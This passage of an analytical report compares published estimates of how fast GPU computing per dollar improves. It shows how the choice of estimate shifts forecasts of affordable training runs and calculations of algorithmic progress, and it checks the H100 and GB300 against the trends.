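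AI Impacts' FP32 result is well outside the others. Its 95% interval converts to a doubling time of 4.9 to 5.4 years, while Epoch AI's interval for the best GPUs each month is 2.54 to 3.52 years. Differences in prices, chips and years must explain most of that gap. But AI Impacts' interval is probably too narrow, because AI Impacts resampled prices taken every ten days, and the same few GPUs could offer the best value for months. Epoch AI raised a related concern about the tensor-core estimate, which it said was based on nine data points.

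A difference between two doubling times can be real even when their intervals overlap. Counting sparsity shortens Del Sozzo and colleagues' doubling time from 2.0 years to 1.7 for the same chips at the same prices. An unusual price would affect both figures, so the difference between them is more certain than either one.

### What the choice does to a forecast

If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a fixed budget buys 16 times as much after ten years. If it doubles every 1.7 years, the budget buys 59 times as much. How much this matters depends on whether the budget is also growing. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when developers could afford a training run 1,000 times as large as today's:

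| Growth in spending | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year | 4.5 years | 4.2 years |
| None | 25 years | 17 years |

The choice of hardware trend moves the forecast date by about four months if training costs keep growing at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, but by eight years if spending stops growing. A forecaster who expects investment to level off therefore needs to choose the trend much more carefully.

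AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an older forecast of how long training runs could keep growing, assumed that the largest runs grew about tenfold a year while the cost of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Under those assumptions, the cost of the largest run would rise 1,000-fold in 4.0 years if computing costs fell at the fastest rate and in 3.3 years if they fell at the slowest, so a threefold disagreement about hardware changed the answer by less than a year.

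Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. Pilz and colleagues start with a two-year doubling time and add a further gain of up to tenfold from specialized hardware, such as support for lower precision. That is valid for Epoch AI's FP32 trend, which excludes those gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend has the same doubling time but already includes tensor cores, so adding the gain there would count it twice. Pilz and colleagues make a similar mistake with older processors when they present a 42% yearly fall in Intel's prices and a 29% yearly rise in performance as separate gains. The 42% is quality-adjusted, so it already includes the better performance.

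### What it does to estimates of algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let a model do the same task with fewer operations. One way to estimate this progress is to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls and then divide out the part that comes from cheaper hardware:

algorithmic progress = yearly fall in price of a task ÷ yearly rise in computing per dollar

Both terms are factors, such as 4.6 and 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues use this method with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They focus on open-weight models because competition among the companies serving them should keep prices close to cost. Among models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 4.7 a year on a set of contest math problems.

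For hardware, they use Rahman's 30%, but they treat it as a yearly fall in cost and multiply their results by 0.7, which is the same as dividing by 1.43. Rahman's figure is a rise in performance per dollar, so the right divisor is 1.30. Correcting this raises their estimates from 3.2 and 3.3 to 3.5 and 3.6.

| Hardware trend | Divisor | Science questions | Contest math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman's 30%, as Gundlach and colleagues applied it | 1.43 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
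| Rahman's 30%, as a rise in performance per dollar | 1.30 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 1.41 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.49 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026, mid-2024 to late 2025 only | 1.78 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The last row uses the growth in average TPP per dollar between the second quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, nearly the same period that the price data cover. This growth probably overstates the effect of hardware, because companies also served models on chips they had bought earlier. But a long-run average of 30% may well understate the effect, because the period included the switch to Blackwell.

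The choice of hardware trend matters less than the uncertainty in the prices or the choice of models. With a divisor of 1.30, the 90% interval for the science questions runs from 1.7 to 7.4. When Gundlach and colleagues include all open models, the price on those questions falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Dividing that by any of the hardware trends gives a result below 1, which would mean that algorithms got worse. More likely, many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap score on that test.

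The hardware trend also determines how the formula treats lower precision. Suppose a company doubles its output by serving a model in 4 bits instead of 8. The extra output counts as algorithmic progress if the analyst divides by a trend for FP16, but as hardware progress if the trend follows each chip's lowest precision, as Huang's law does.

Policy papers use these estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines hardware gains of 1.3 times a year with algorithmic gains in training of 3 times a year. At those rates, a fixed training budget would go about 900 times as far after five years, or about 1,800 times as far with Epoch AI's hardware estimate of 1.49. The algorithmic estimate measures performance per operation, so it doesn't depend on hardware prices. A limit on the number of operations in a training run would therefore need to tighten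 at the same rate under either hardware trend, but officials would reach different conclusions about how many groups could afford a run of that size.

### The GB300 and the H100 against the published trends

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in early 2023 and that of a GB300 at about $42,000 in mid-2025. The table uses nominal prices to compare the gain in performance per dollar over those 2.25 years with the gain each trend would have predicted.

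| Trend | Predicted gain | Actual gain on the same measure |
|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues, FP32 on ordinary cores | 1.7× | 0.9× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 with tensor cores | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 2.2× | 1.8× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 with sparsity | 2.5× | 1.8× |
| Epoch AI, 2026, TPP | 2.3× | 2.7× |

The GB300 falls short of both FP16 trends, as one would expect if Nvidia could gain from tensor cores and sparsity only once. It beats the TPP trend only because of its extra FP4 speed. Without that, the gain in TPP would also be 1.8-fold.
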